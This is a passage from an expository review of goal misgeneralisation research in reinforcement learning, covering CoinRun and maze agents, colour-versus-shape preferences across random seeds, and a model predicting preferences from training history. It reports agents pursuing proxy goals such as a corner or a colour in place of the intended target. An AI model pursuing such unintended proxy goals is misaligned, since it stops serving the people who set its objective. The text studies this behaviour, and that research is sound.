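They attribute the difference to the two learning objectives. For example, an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line only has to decide whether to accept or reject the current part, so in principle its actor can ignore everything else. Its critic has to predict the total reward, which also depends on factors such as how many parts are still to come.

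These figures do not apply directly to the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic shared their convolutional layers and had separate networks only on top of them. But this sharing makes it less likely that a difference in architecture caused the mismatch. Some lists of sources of bias include the learning objective itself. If it is counted, the conclusion is correct but adds little to the fact that the actor and critic were trained to do different things.

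### Inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of Langosco's networks and found that it had partly learned both goals, the cheese and the corner, although the maze experiments suggest a choice between them. The network they chose had been trained with the cheese placed at random within the top right 5 × 5 squares.

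Mini's team tested the mouse on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner forked at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The team could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy using three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork or the corner.

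The effect of straight-line distance is odd because a mouse that simply maximised its discounted reward would respond only to the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. The network seems to have learned a rule that depends partly on straight-line distance, which works well enough when the cheese is always near the corner.

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In eleven of the channels, the positive activations moved with the cheese. The team replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most probable move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it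 was in the same place.

Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best near the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

The evidence that the network represents the corner is weaker. Mini's team took the activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and subtracted those for the same maze without one. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

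The cheese channels do not necessarily represent a goal. One reader of the team's earlier online post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, objected that they may only encode where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a motivation. The reply was that "motivation" was shorthand for the whole circuit that draws the mouse to a place, of which the channels are one part. Other networks may have no channels dedicated to a single target. The Heist agent, for example, used the same channels for all its targets and distinguished them by activation level.

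Langosco's team trained fifteen maze networks, placing the cheese in regions that ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. Mini and colleagues report that the two networks with the smallest regions did not go for cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The mixture of goals therefore appeared only in networks for which locating the cheese was useful during training. A mouse that always finds the cheese in the same square can earn the full reward without detecting it. For the other networks, an account based on inductive bias has to explain how much weight the mouse gives to each cue, rather than which of two goals it learned.

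### Does inductive bias decide which goal an agent learns?

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new environments, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because an agent trained under both may still learn the intended goal. They argue that most real tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm favour the proxy.

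"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that agents will favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that they achieve more often. For example, when the intended goal is to open chests, collecting keys is a frequent proxy because the agent must collect a key before it can open any chest.

If a proxy earns exactly as much reward as the intended goal in training, the reward cannot explain why an agent favours the proxy. But attributing that preference to inductive bias is nearly circular unless one can say beforehand which goal the bias favours.

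Langosco's team saw the agent run past the coin and inferred that running right was easier to learn than going to the coin. They had not measured how simple each policy was for their network or how quickly the network learned each one separately, as researchers did for the shapes and colours of digits. When they varied the training, they changed the data, by moving some of the coins, and not the bias. The runs with randomly placed coins show that the agent can learn the intended goal when the reward favours it, but not why it favours running right when both goals earn the same reward. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own account, which shows that both outcomes are possible but does not predict which one training will produce.

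It is also harder to tell which policy is simpler in the maze than in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent can run right without knowing where the coin is, so running right is plausibly simpler than fetching the coin. In the maze, the mouse has to find its way whether it is heading for the corner or the cheese, so the two policies differ only in how they identify the destination. A fixed destination may still be easier to learn, but someone would have to measure this.

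*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post from 2022, applies the idea behind the volume hypothesis to goals. It argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights than a complex one, so more weight settings produce it. The post proposes perturbing and retraining hundreds of copies of a network to estimate how much of the weight space each solution occupies, or replacing parts of a network with random values to see how easily its behaviour breaks down. Its two authors did not have time to run either experiment.

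## Colour or shape: what changes when only the random seed changes

Retraining an agent hundreds of times is practical if the game is small enough. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 maze agents and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to find a yellow line, and it seemed to generalise by colour, going for a yellow gem instead of a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek wanted to know why. They found that the retrained agents' preferences varied with the colours in the test and with the random seed.

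### A smaller maze

The original test slightly favoured the gem. The game shrinks the screen from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In large mazes this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

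Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in identical pure colours. They used only 5 × 5 mazes and removed the dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. As before, the first agent they trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Every agent played the same 1,000 test levels, each with two objects, and an episode ended when the agent reached either one.

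An agent's preference for an object is the share of levels in which it reached that object first. In such a small maze, an agent can easily step on one object on its way to the other. To allow for this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated a score of 80 per cent as a full preference.

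Average episode length measured the agents' competence. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took about 96. Preference scores need this second measurement because a score of 50 per cent could come from a skilled agent with no preference between the objects or from one that moves at random.

### Red, green and blue lines

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were competent but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, although others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became much less competent.

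This is puzzling if the agents were weighing colour against shape, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how the agent receives an image. A screen reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so the network has no single "yellow" signal. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

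| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it uses only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, as if it preferred colour. If the line is green instead, it sees both objects equally well, and if it goes to the line, it looks as if it prefers shape. An agent that uses only the red channel cannot see the green line, so it goes to the yellow gem.

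The proposal explains well why an agent ignores a line it cannot detect. It only partly explains why other agents chose the green line, because the yellow gem is just as bright in the green channel. An agent relying on that channel alone would not favour either object, so something else, perhaps the line's shape, must have led these agents to choose it.

### Black backgrounds

The proposal also has to explain why far more agents chose the green line than the red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels and could make the line easier to see in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between the two, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they had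 learned to use both channels.

If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, less than they had expected. Test noise can explain little of the rest, because each agent's score over 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to prefer the shape of the line and, less strongly, green.

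In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one channel, so they expected no misgeneralisation. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, which they could not explain. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel cannot explain which one an agent pursued. This may be a truer test of colour against shape than the original experiment, with the seed determining which one an agent follows.

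### What the encoding fixed and what chance decided

The colour encoding determined which rules were available to the agents. Yellow is encoded as red plus green, so "go to what is bright in the red channel" and "go to what is bright in the green channel" both lead to the yellow line. The encoding also determined which test objects an agent would fail to see. None of this varied with the seed. The backgrounds affected how easy each channel was to use, and so probably how many agents came to rely on it.

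Which channel a particular agent used depended on chance. The seed changed both the starting weights and the mazes, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. But the mazes all came from the same generator, and no maze with a yellow line in it gives more support to one channel's rule than to the other's, so changing the mazes was much like changing the order of examples.

An inductive bias of this kind is a distribution over outcomes, and one trained agent is a single draw from it. Mingard and colleagues treated the bias of small networks the same way when they estimated how often random weights produced each Boolean function. If a training procedure produces two kinds of agent equally often, there is a one in four chance that three runs will all produce the same kind, and a researcher could easily mistake this result for a strong bias. With 100 runs, the observed share of each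 kind will usually be within ten percentage points of the true share.

The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. The first 100 agents differed when tested with the green line but looked fairly uniform when tested with the red line. A researcher who used only the red line could have concluded that they all generalised by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to influence their maze agents more than colour did, so a preference for colour is not a general property of such agents.

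Variation between seeds limits what inductive bias can explain. When nearly every seed gives the same result, the bias of the training procedure is a reasonable explanation. When the seeds split evenly between two results, the bias explains why those two are common, but not why a given agent ended up with one of them. Explaining that would require tracing how the agent's starting weights and early experience led to its result.

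### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for outliers among 512 agents trained to find a white line on a black background. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. The white line is visible in all three colour channels, so agents can find it in more ways. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

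A search through so many scores will always find some extreme ones, and a single case is weak evidence of how common such agents are. But the behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, since each score is based on 1,000 levels. An outcome that occurs once in 500 runs will be missing from a set of 100 runs about 82 per cent of the time, and a developer who trains one agent will almost never see it.

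### Equal test scores, different shortcuts

Supervised networks vary in a similar way. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained did so on pixelated photographs. The team also ran what they call stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular weakness, on several other systems. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

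Their experiments with language are closer to the maze, because they show how much each model relied on a specific shortcut. The researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. They then tested the models on sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone identified by profession, and compared each model's gender associations with the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of about the same width, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types.

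Accuracy on the main task hardly predicted which models relied on the stereotypes. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so some of the differences arose before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model tested, and that claims about an architecture or a learning algorithm require tests on models trained with several seeds.

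Behaviour can also vary within a single agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice was "often inexplicable". Dorn's team suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment. If so, testing one agent in a few environments can mislead in the same way as testing only a few seeds.

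### Do larger models vary less?

Researchers rarely retrain large language models just to change the seed because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, even fine-tuning them is expensive. Evidence from smaller models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differ between such runs. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions never did.

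Models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still follow different rules where the training data are ambiguous. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, and every question in training fitted both rules. The other training sentences could favour either rule, and in one setting 90 per cent of them favoured the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary.

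On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule. The extra capacity made individual models more consistent, but which rule a model learned still depended on the random seed.

Zhao's team also studied Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the final layers with random weights and trained 80 copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10 per cent questions, the copies with half a billion parameters split into a group that gave valid answers and a group that mostly did not, while all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. The larger model split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions. However, the groups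 differed in capability, rather than having learned different rules that fitted the data equally well.

Papers on later stages of training also disagree about how much the seed matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Across three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward, this measure changed by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Changing the seed made more difference than changing the reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs differed by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote for a benchmark score. By contrast, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives typical standard deviations of only 0.012 to 0.076 in how often models agreed with a political party's positions. But these figures come from three seeds and from topics that the training covered, where one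 would expect runs to differ least.

If retraining is impractical, looking inside a model may reveal which rule it has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In training, a model could succeed by checking either that the brackets nested properly or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy, but they differed on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but does not nest properly.

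One-layer models never learned nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. A penalty on large weights pushed two-layer models towards nesting but three-layer models towards counting, so it did not consistently favour the simpler rule.

Li's team could usually predict that a model would follow the nesting rule if parts of it attended to the places where nesting broke down in ordinary, training-like strings. Some of these parts worked against the nesting rule, so they indicated that a model would follow the rule but did not always cause it to. Li's team needed many separately trained models to check that this indicator was reliable, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider retraining on that scale infeasible for frontier models.

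## Maze agents trained on two goals in turn: predicting preferences from training history

The agents in the colour and shape experiments each learned one goal, starting from random weights. Large systems usually train in several stages, so the weights from one stage become part of the inductive bias for the next. Brown and Young, whose maze agents tended to choose objects by shape more than colour, studied this effect in May 2026. They trained agents on one goal or on two goals in turn, measured which objects the agents preferred afterwards, and built a small mathematical model that predicts these preferences from the training history.

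### Twelve goals and 276 choices

Each maze has 8 × 8 squares, of which about a fifth are walls. The agent and its goal start in random empty squares. The goal is one of twelve objects: a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, coloured black, red or blue. The agent sees the maze as an image with 16 × 16 pixels per square. It learns with PPO, the method Langosco's team used, and has a small convolutional network of 4.8 million weights.

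One-stage agents were trained on a single object, while two-stage agents were trained on one object and then on another, starting the second stage with the weights from the first. Some mazes contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. Brown and Young looked for patterns in the preferences of 108 agents, and later fitted their predictive model to 298 agents.

For the tests, the researchers added a fourth colour, green, and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For every agent and pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object or neither. For a one-stage agent, 253 pairs leave out the object it trained on, so its training reward gives it no reason to choose either one. No choice counts as correct here, unlike in studies of goal misgeneralisation, where the designer intended a particular goal.

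### Do the agents have consistent preferences?

An agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over plus signs and plus signs over crosses would have no ranking to predict. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If objects A and B have the scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

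An object that leads by 200 points should win 76 per cent of the time. "Neither object" counts as an extra competitor with a score of zero. Most objects scored below zero on average, so the agents usually did not pursue whatever object was in the maze.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs. One number per object therefore summarises most of an agent's choices, so these agents are more orderly than the ones whose behaviour Dorn's team often could not explain. A consistent ranking does not prove that an agent has goals in any richer sense, since a simple reflex that responds more strongly to some patterns of pixels would also produce a consistent ranking.

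### Salience, persistence and suppression

Some features influenced the agents more than others, a difference Brown and Young call saliency. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak one for diamonds. Averaged over the one-stage agents, shapes had more influence than colours, with the cross having the most and black the least. Agents trained on black objects chose objects by shape. The maze walls are also black, so an agent that approached everything black would head for walls as well as goals.

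Early preferences also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to most other objects. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first goal, even though it was absent from the second.

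This persistence needs careful interpretation because the comparison used mazes without distractors. The red cross was the only object in the second stage, so an agent that would also have run to a blue diamond never met one and lost no reward. The new training therefore left the old preference untested, and many policies that respond differently to blue diamonds would have fitted the second stage equally well.

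The third pattern appears when the two goals share a feature. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This is probably because an agent that already goes to red objects will find the red cross without attending to its shape. The learning curves support this explanation. Most agents earned less reward for a while after the goal changed, but some showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

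Suppression makes the order of training matter. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if they were trained on the cross second rather than first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences without examining the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them.

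The method first describes each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. If w is the list of hidden numbers, the value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw.

S is the ten-by-ten saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries control how strongly each feature affects learning and choice. The other entries allow for confusion between features, where training on one changes the value of another.

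Under a standard choice formula, the agent reaches an object with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the object's value. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, so when the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability Π = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The simulated training changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = Π + τh(Π).

This is gradient ascent, and it imitates how the real agent's training raises its expected reward. The term h(Π) is the entropy of the choice, which measures its randomness and is highest when Π is one half. This term keeps the value of the goal from growing without limit, and J reaches its maximum at v = 1/τ. For a two-stage agent, the simulation repeats this with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

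Finally, the method compares the predicted choices with the real ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the observed share of each of the three outcomes, q is the predicted share, and the sum runs over the outcomes. It is zero when the prediction is exact. The fitting procedure adjusts S, τ and the starting level of w to make the average divergence as small as possible over some 82,000 comparisons. That is 57 adjustable numbers in total, and all 298 agents share them. Only the training history differs from one agent to the next.

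### A worked example

Without distractors, the result of a training stage has a simple formula. If w₀ is the list of hidden numbers at the start of the stage and training runs until it settles, then

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. The formula is a projection, the shortest move that gives the goal its target value of 1/τ. The size of the move depends on how far the goal's current value is below the target.

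In an invented example with two features, "cross" and "red", S has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so shape is twice as salient as colour. The starting values are zero and the target value is 5. An agent trains on a red cross, for which φ = (1, 1). Then Sᵀφ = (2, 1) and ‖Sᵀφ‖² = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so w = (2, 1), and multiplying by S gives feature values of 4 for "cross" and 1 for "red". A black cross is therefore worth 4, a red ring 1 and the red cross 5. With equal saliencies, the black cross and the red ring would each be worth 2.5. Doubling the salience of shape makes it four times as valuable as colour because salience multiplies the value once in learning and again in choosing.

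When the agent is offered a black cross and a red ring, the weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for the cross, e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the ring and e⁰ = 1 for neither. It should reach the cross 93.6 per cent of the time, the ring 4.7 per cent and neither 1.7 per cent.

Adding "ring" as a third feature, with the same salience as "cross", extends the example to two stages. If the agent first trains on a red ring, rings become worth 4 and red becomes worth 1. The red cross then starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red. The shortfall is therefore 4 instead of 5, so every gain is four-fifths as large as it would be without the first stage.

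| Training history | Value of "cross" | Value of "ring" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

This small calculation reproduces the persistence of the old shape, the strengthening of the shared colour and the suppression of the new shape. Oddly, it also predicts that an agent that has just finished training on red crosses would choose a black ring over a black cross about twice as often as the reverse.

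Brown and Young's actual fit is less extreme, with τ = 0.698. This gives a target value of about 1.4 and implies that a trained agent reaches a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

### How well the predictions do

Brown and Young compared the model with several altered versions to find out which parts of it matter. The table gives the average KL divergence, so lower numbers are better.

| Version | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting to agents without |
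|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but allows no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Allows no confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

No model that adds up feature values could get below 0.125 on all agents, even if it gave each agent its own set of values. The full model closes 89 per cent of the gap between blind guessing and that limit, using 57 numbers instead of 2,980. It does almost as well on histories left out of the fitting, at 0.153. It picks the right object in 88 per cent of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. That figure falls to 79 per cent when the outcome "neither" is excluded, so part of its accuracy comes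 from predicting how often an agent reaches any object.

The middle column is the most convincing evidence. Brown and Young measured the saliencies on agents that had learned one goal, then used them to predict the preferences of agents that had learned two. Because the saliencies were measured separately from the preferences they predict, the explanation by inductive bias isn't circular. The predictions were less accurate than those of a model fitted to all the data, but much better than guessing.

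### What the model leaves open

The version that ignores training order does nearly as well as the full model. On held-out histories the two score 0.155 and 0.153, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. Leaving out the first stage altogether makes the predictions much worse. The agents' preferences therefore depend strongly on what they trained on and much less on the order. Brown and Young draw the same conclusion, and add that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

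The worked example suggests why order matters so little on average. Reversing the stages changes the value of "cross" from 3.2 to 4, whereas leaving crosses out of training reduces it to 0. Order also has little effect unless the two goals share a feature, and each of the twelve goals shares a feature with only five of the other eleven.

The transfer test gives more support for including training order in the model. The full model and the order-free version are identical for agents with only one training stage, so fitting them to those agents should give the same saliencies. They then differ only in how they simulate a second stage, and the full model does better by 0.017, about eight times its lead on all agents. When the order-free version is fitted to all the agents, its saliencies may shift to compensate for ignoring order. But this is a single comparison with no error estimate.

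A second weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable for averages, such as the finding that first goals persist, because chance differences between runs tend to cancel out. The argument does not extend to individual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found opposite preferences in agents that differed only in their seeds, so the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds might not have done so with another seed. Single runs also cannot show how much of the model's remaining error is due to chance, which no account of the training history could predict.

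All the agents also used the same small convolutional architecture, training algorithm and kind of maze, and none was trained in more than two stages. Brown and Young name agents that learn the value of each action, instead of a policy, as an important case to try next. The analysis also assumes that the values of an object's features add up. Giving every agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects would lower the limit from 0.125 to 0.092, so some agents seem to value particular combinations, such as a red cross, more or less than the sum of the parts.

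The saliency matrix also describes a bias without explaining it. Crosses influence these agents more than diamonds do, but the only way to learn this was to train agents on both and observe their behaviour. The model could not predict how agents would respond to a star until someone had measured its salience.

### Why shape here and colour before?

Langosco and colleagues found that their agents preferred colour across several seeds. The colour channels explain part of that result, but not why Brown and Young's agents tended to prefer shape.

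Brown and Young attribute it to the inductive biases of convolutional networks and cite two papers on object recognition, but neither paper gives much evidence that the preference is built in. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed a network an object with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and tested which of the two it treated as more similar to the first. A network trained on ImageNet chose the object with the same shape 68 per cent of the time on photographs from psychology experiments, and 97 per cent on pictures from the web. But the network could have learned this preference from its training, because ImageNet's labels name kinds of object, and shape is a good guide to an object's kind. The strength of the preference also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

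The other paper, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018), gives more direct evidence that learning shapes preferences. An untrained convolutional network matched objects by colour 42 per cent of the time, by shape 38 per cent and by texture 20 per cent. After training on labels that followed shape, the network preferred shape, and six examples of each of eight categories were enough. Training on labels that followed colour produced a preference for colour with less data. The starting preference depended on how the images were encoded. An untrained network favoured shape when texture shared the colour channels, so Feinman and Lake put texture in a separate channel.

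Other evidence suggests that colour is usually easier. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that a simple readout from two untrained convolutional networks recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three types of network on images where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When the cues later conflicted, all three types followed colour almost every time, and ten runs of each gave much the same ranking of cues. The team also found that solutions based on the preferred cues take up far more of the weight space, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

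A better explanation may be the way Brown and Young drew their objects. In the images that Scimeca's team used, a shape could appear anywhere and vary in size and rotation, so a network had to recognise many patterns of pixels as the same shape. In the 8 × 8 mazes, a cross always has the same size and orientation and fills a 16 × 16 block of pixels. The network's first filters move four pixels at a time, and sixteen is a multiple of four, so they respond to every cross in the same way wherever it is. Recognising a cross therefore takes little more than matching one fixed pattern, which has a short description.

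The earlier mazes fit this account fairly well. Langosco's mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, so the objects changed size on the screen, and shrinking the image often erased the line. Those agents favoured colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze size and redrew the objects, and their agents, trained on a yellow line, had more mixed preferences. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. In Brown and Young's mazes, where shapes are most uniform, agents favoured shape over colour. The comparison is confounded because the colour channels affected the earlier agents' choices, and those agents also used a different network and saw images of half the width and height. Training new agents on crosses and rings of random size and rotation would test the account directly. If it is right, shape should become less salient.

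The maze results are also more varied than "shape beats colour" suggests. The fitted model gives each feature an overall strength, taken from the diagonal of SSᵀ. Among the features used in training, these strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red and blue are therefore stronger than the diamond, and black lowers the average for colour. Training on one shape also changed how much agents valued other shapes. Training on diamonds made them value circles, which were never goals, while training on crosses made them value rings less. Leaving such effects out of the model raised its error about twelve times as much as ignoring the order of training did.

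### Old goals and the ability to learn new ones

Other researchers had already found that early training can have lasting effects on reinforcement learning agents. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected only 100 data points, they updated its networks on those points 100,000 times, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

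In another run, an agent that updated its networks nine times per step performed badly. When Nikishin's team gave the agent's data to a copy with random weights, the copy learned quickly. The data were good enough, so the agent performed badly because of what earlier training had done to its network. Periodically replacing some or all of the layers with random weights, while keeping the stored data, improved performance on Atari games and simulated robots.

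Brown and Young regard their results as consistent with this work, but the two effects differ in how easily a designer can notice them. The primacy bias stops an agent from earning reward in training, so it shows in the learning curve. The maze agents mostly recovered quickly after the goal changed and then did well, so their old preferences became visible only when a test offered them other objects.

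Plasticity loss, a general loss of the ability to learn, also explains the suppression of new features poorly. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes how researchers moved from studying early overfitting to studying measurable causes, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. Such damage should make any new feature harder to learn. But in the mazes, agents valued the new feature much less when the two goals shared a feature than when they had nothing in common. Blocking predicts this difference, because an agent that already finds the goal has little left to learn.

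If that is right, an old preference should weaken once it starts to reduce the agent's reward, as the equations of latent policy gradients imply. When a maze contains a distractor that attracts the agent, each simulated step lowers the value of the distractor's features and raises the value of the goal's. Using blue diamonds as distractors in the second stage should therefore remove much of the preference for them.

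*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that language models lost much of the compassion for animals they had learned at an intermediate stage when they were later trained for helpfulness, but kept it when they were later trained on code. This would fit the maze results if helpfulness training bears on compassion and training on code rarely does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that how rewards were assigned in earlier training changed how fast a model learned afterwards. Two models with the same evaluation scores could need different amounts of further training to correct, and a model with better scores could learn more slowly than one with worse scores.

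## Cheese in the corner: simple policies, rare levels and worst-case training

An agent can pass through several policies while training on a single goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was often in the top left corner of a room. The mouse learned to head for the corner before it learned to go to the cheese wherever it was, an order the team attribute to the policies' complexity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses similar mazes to study what share of levels must have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse learns the intended goal, and how a designer can give those levels more weight.

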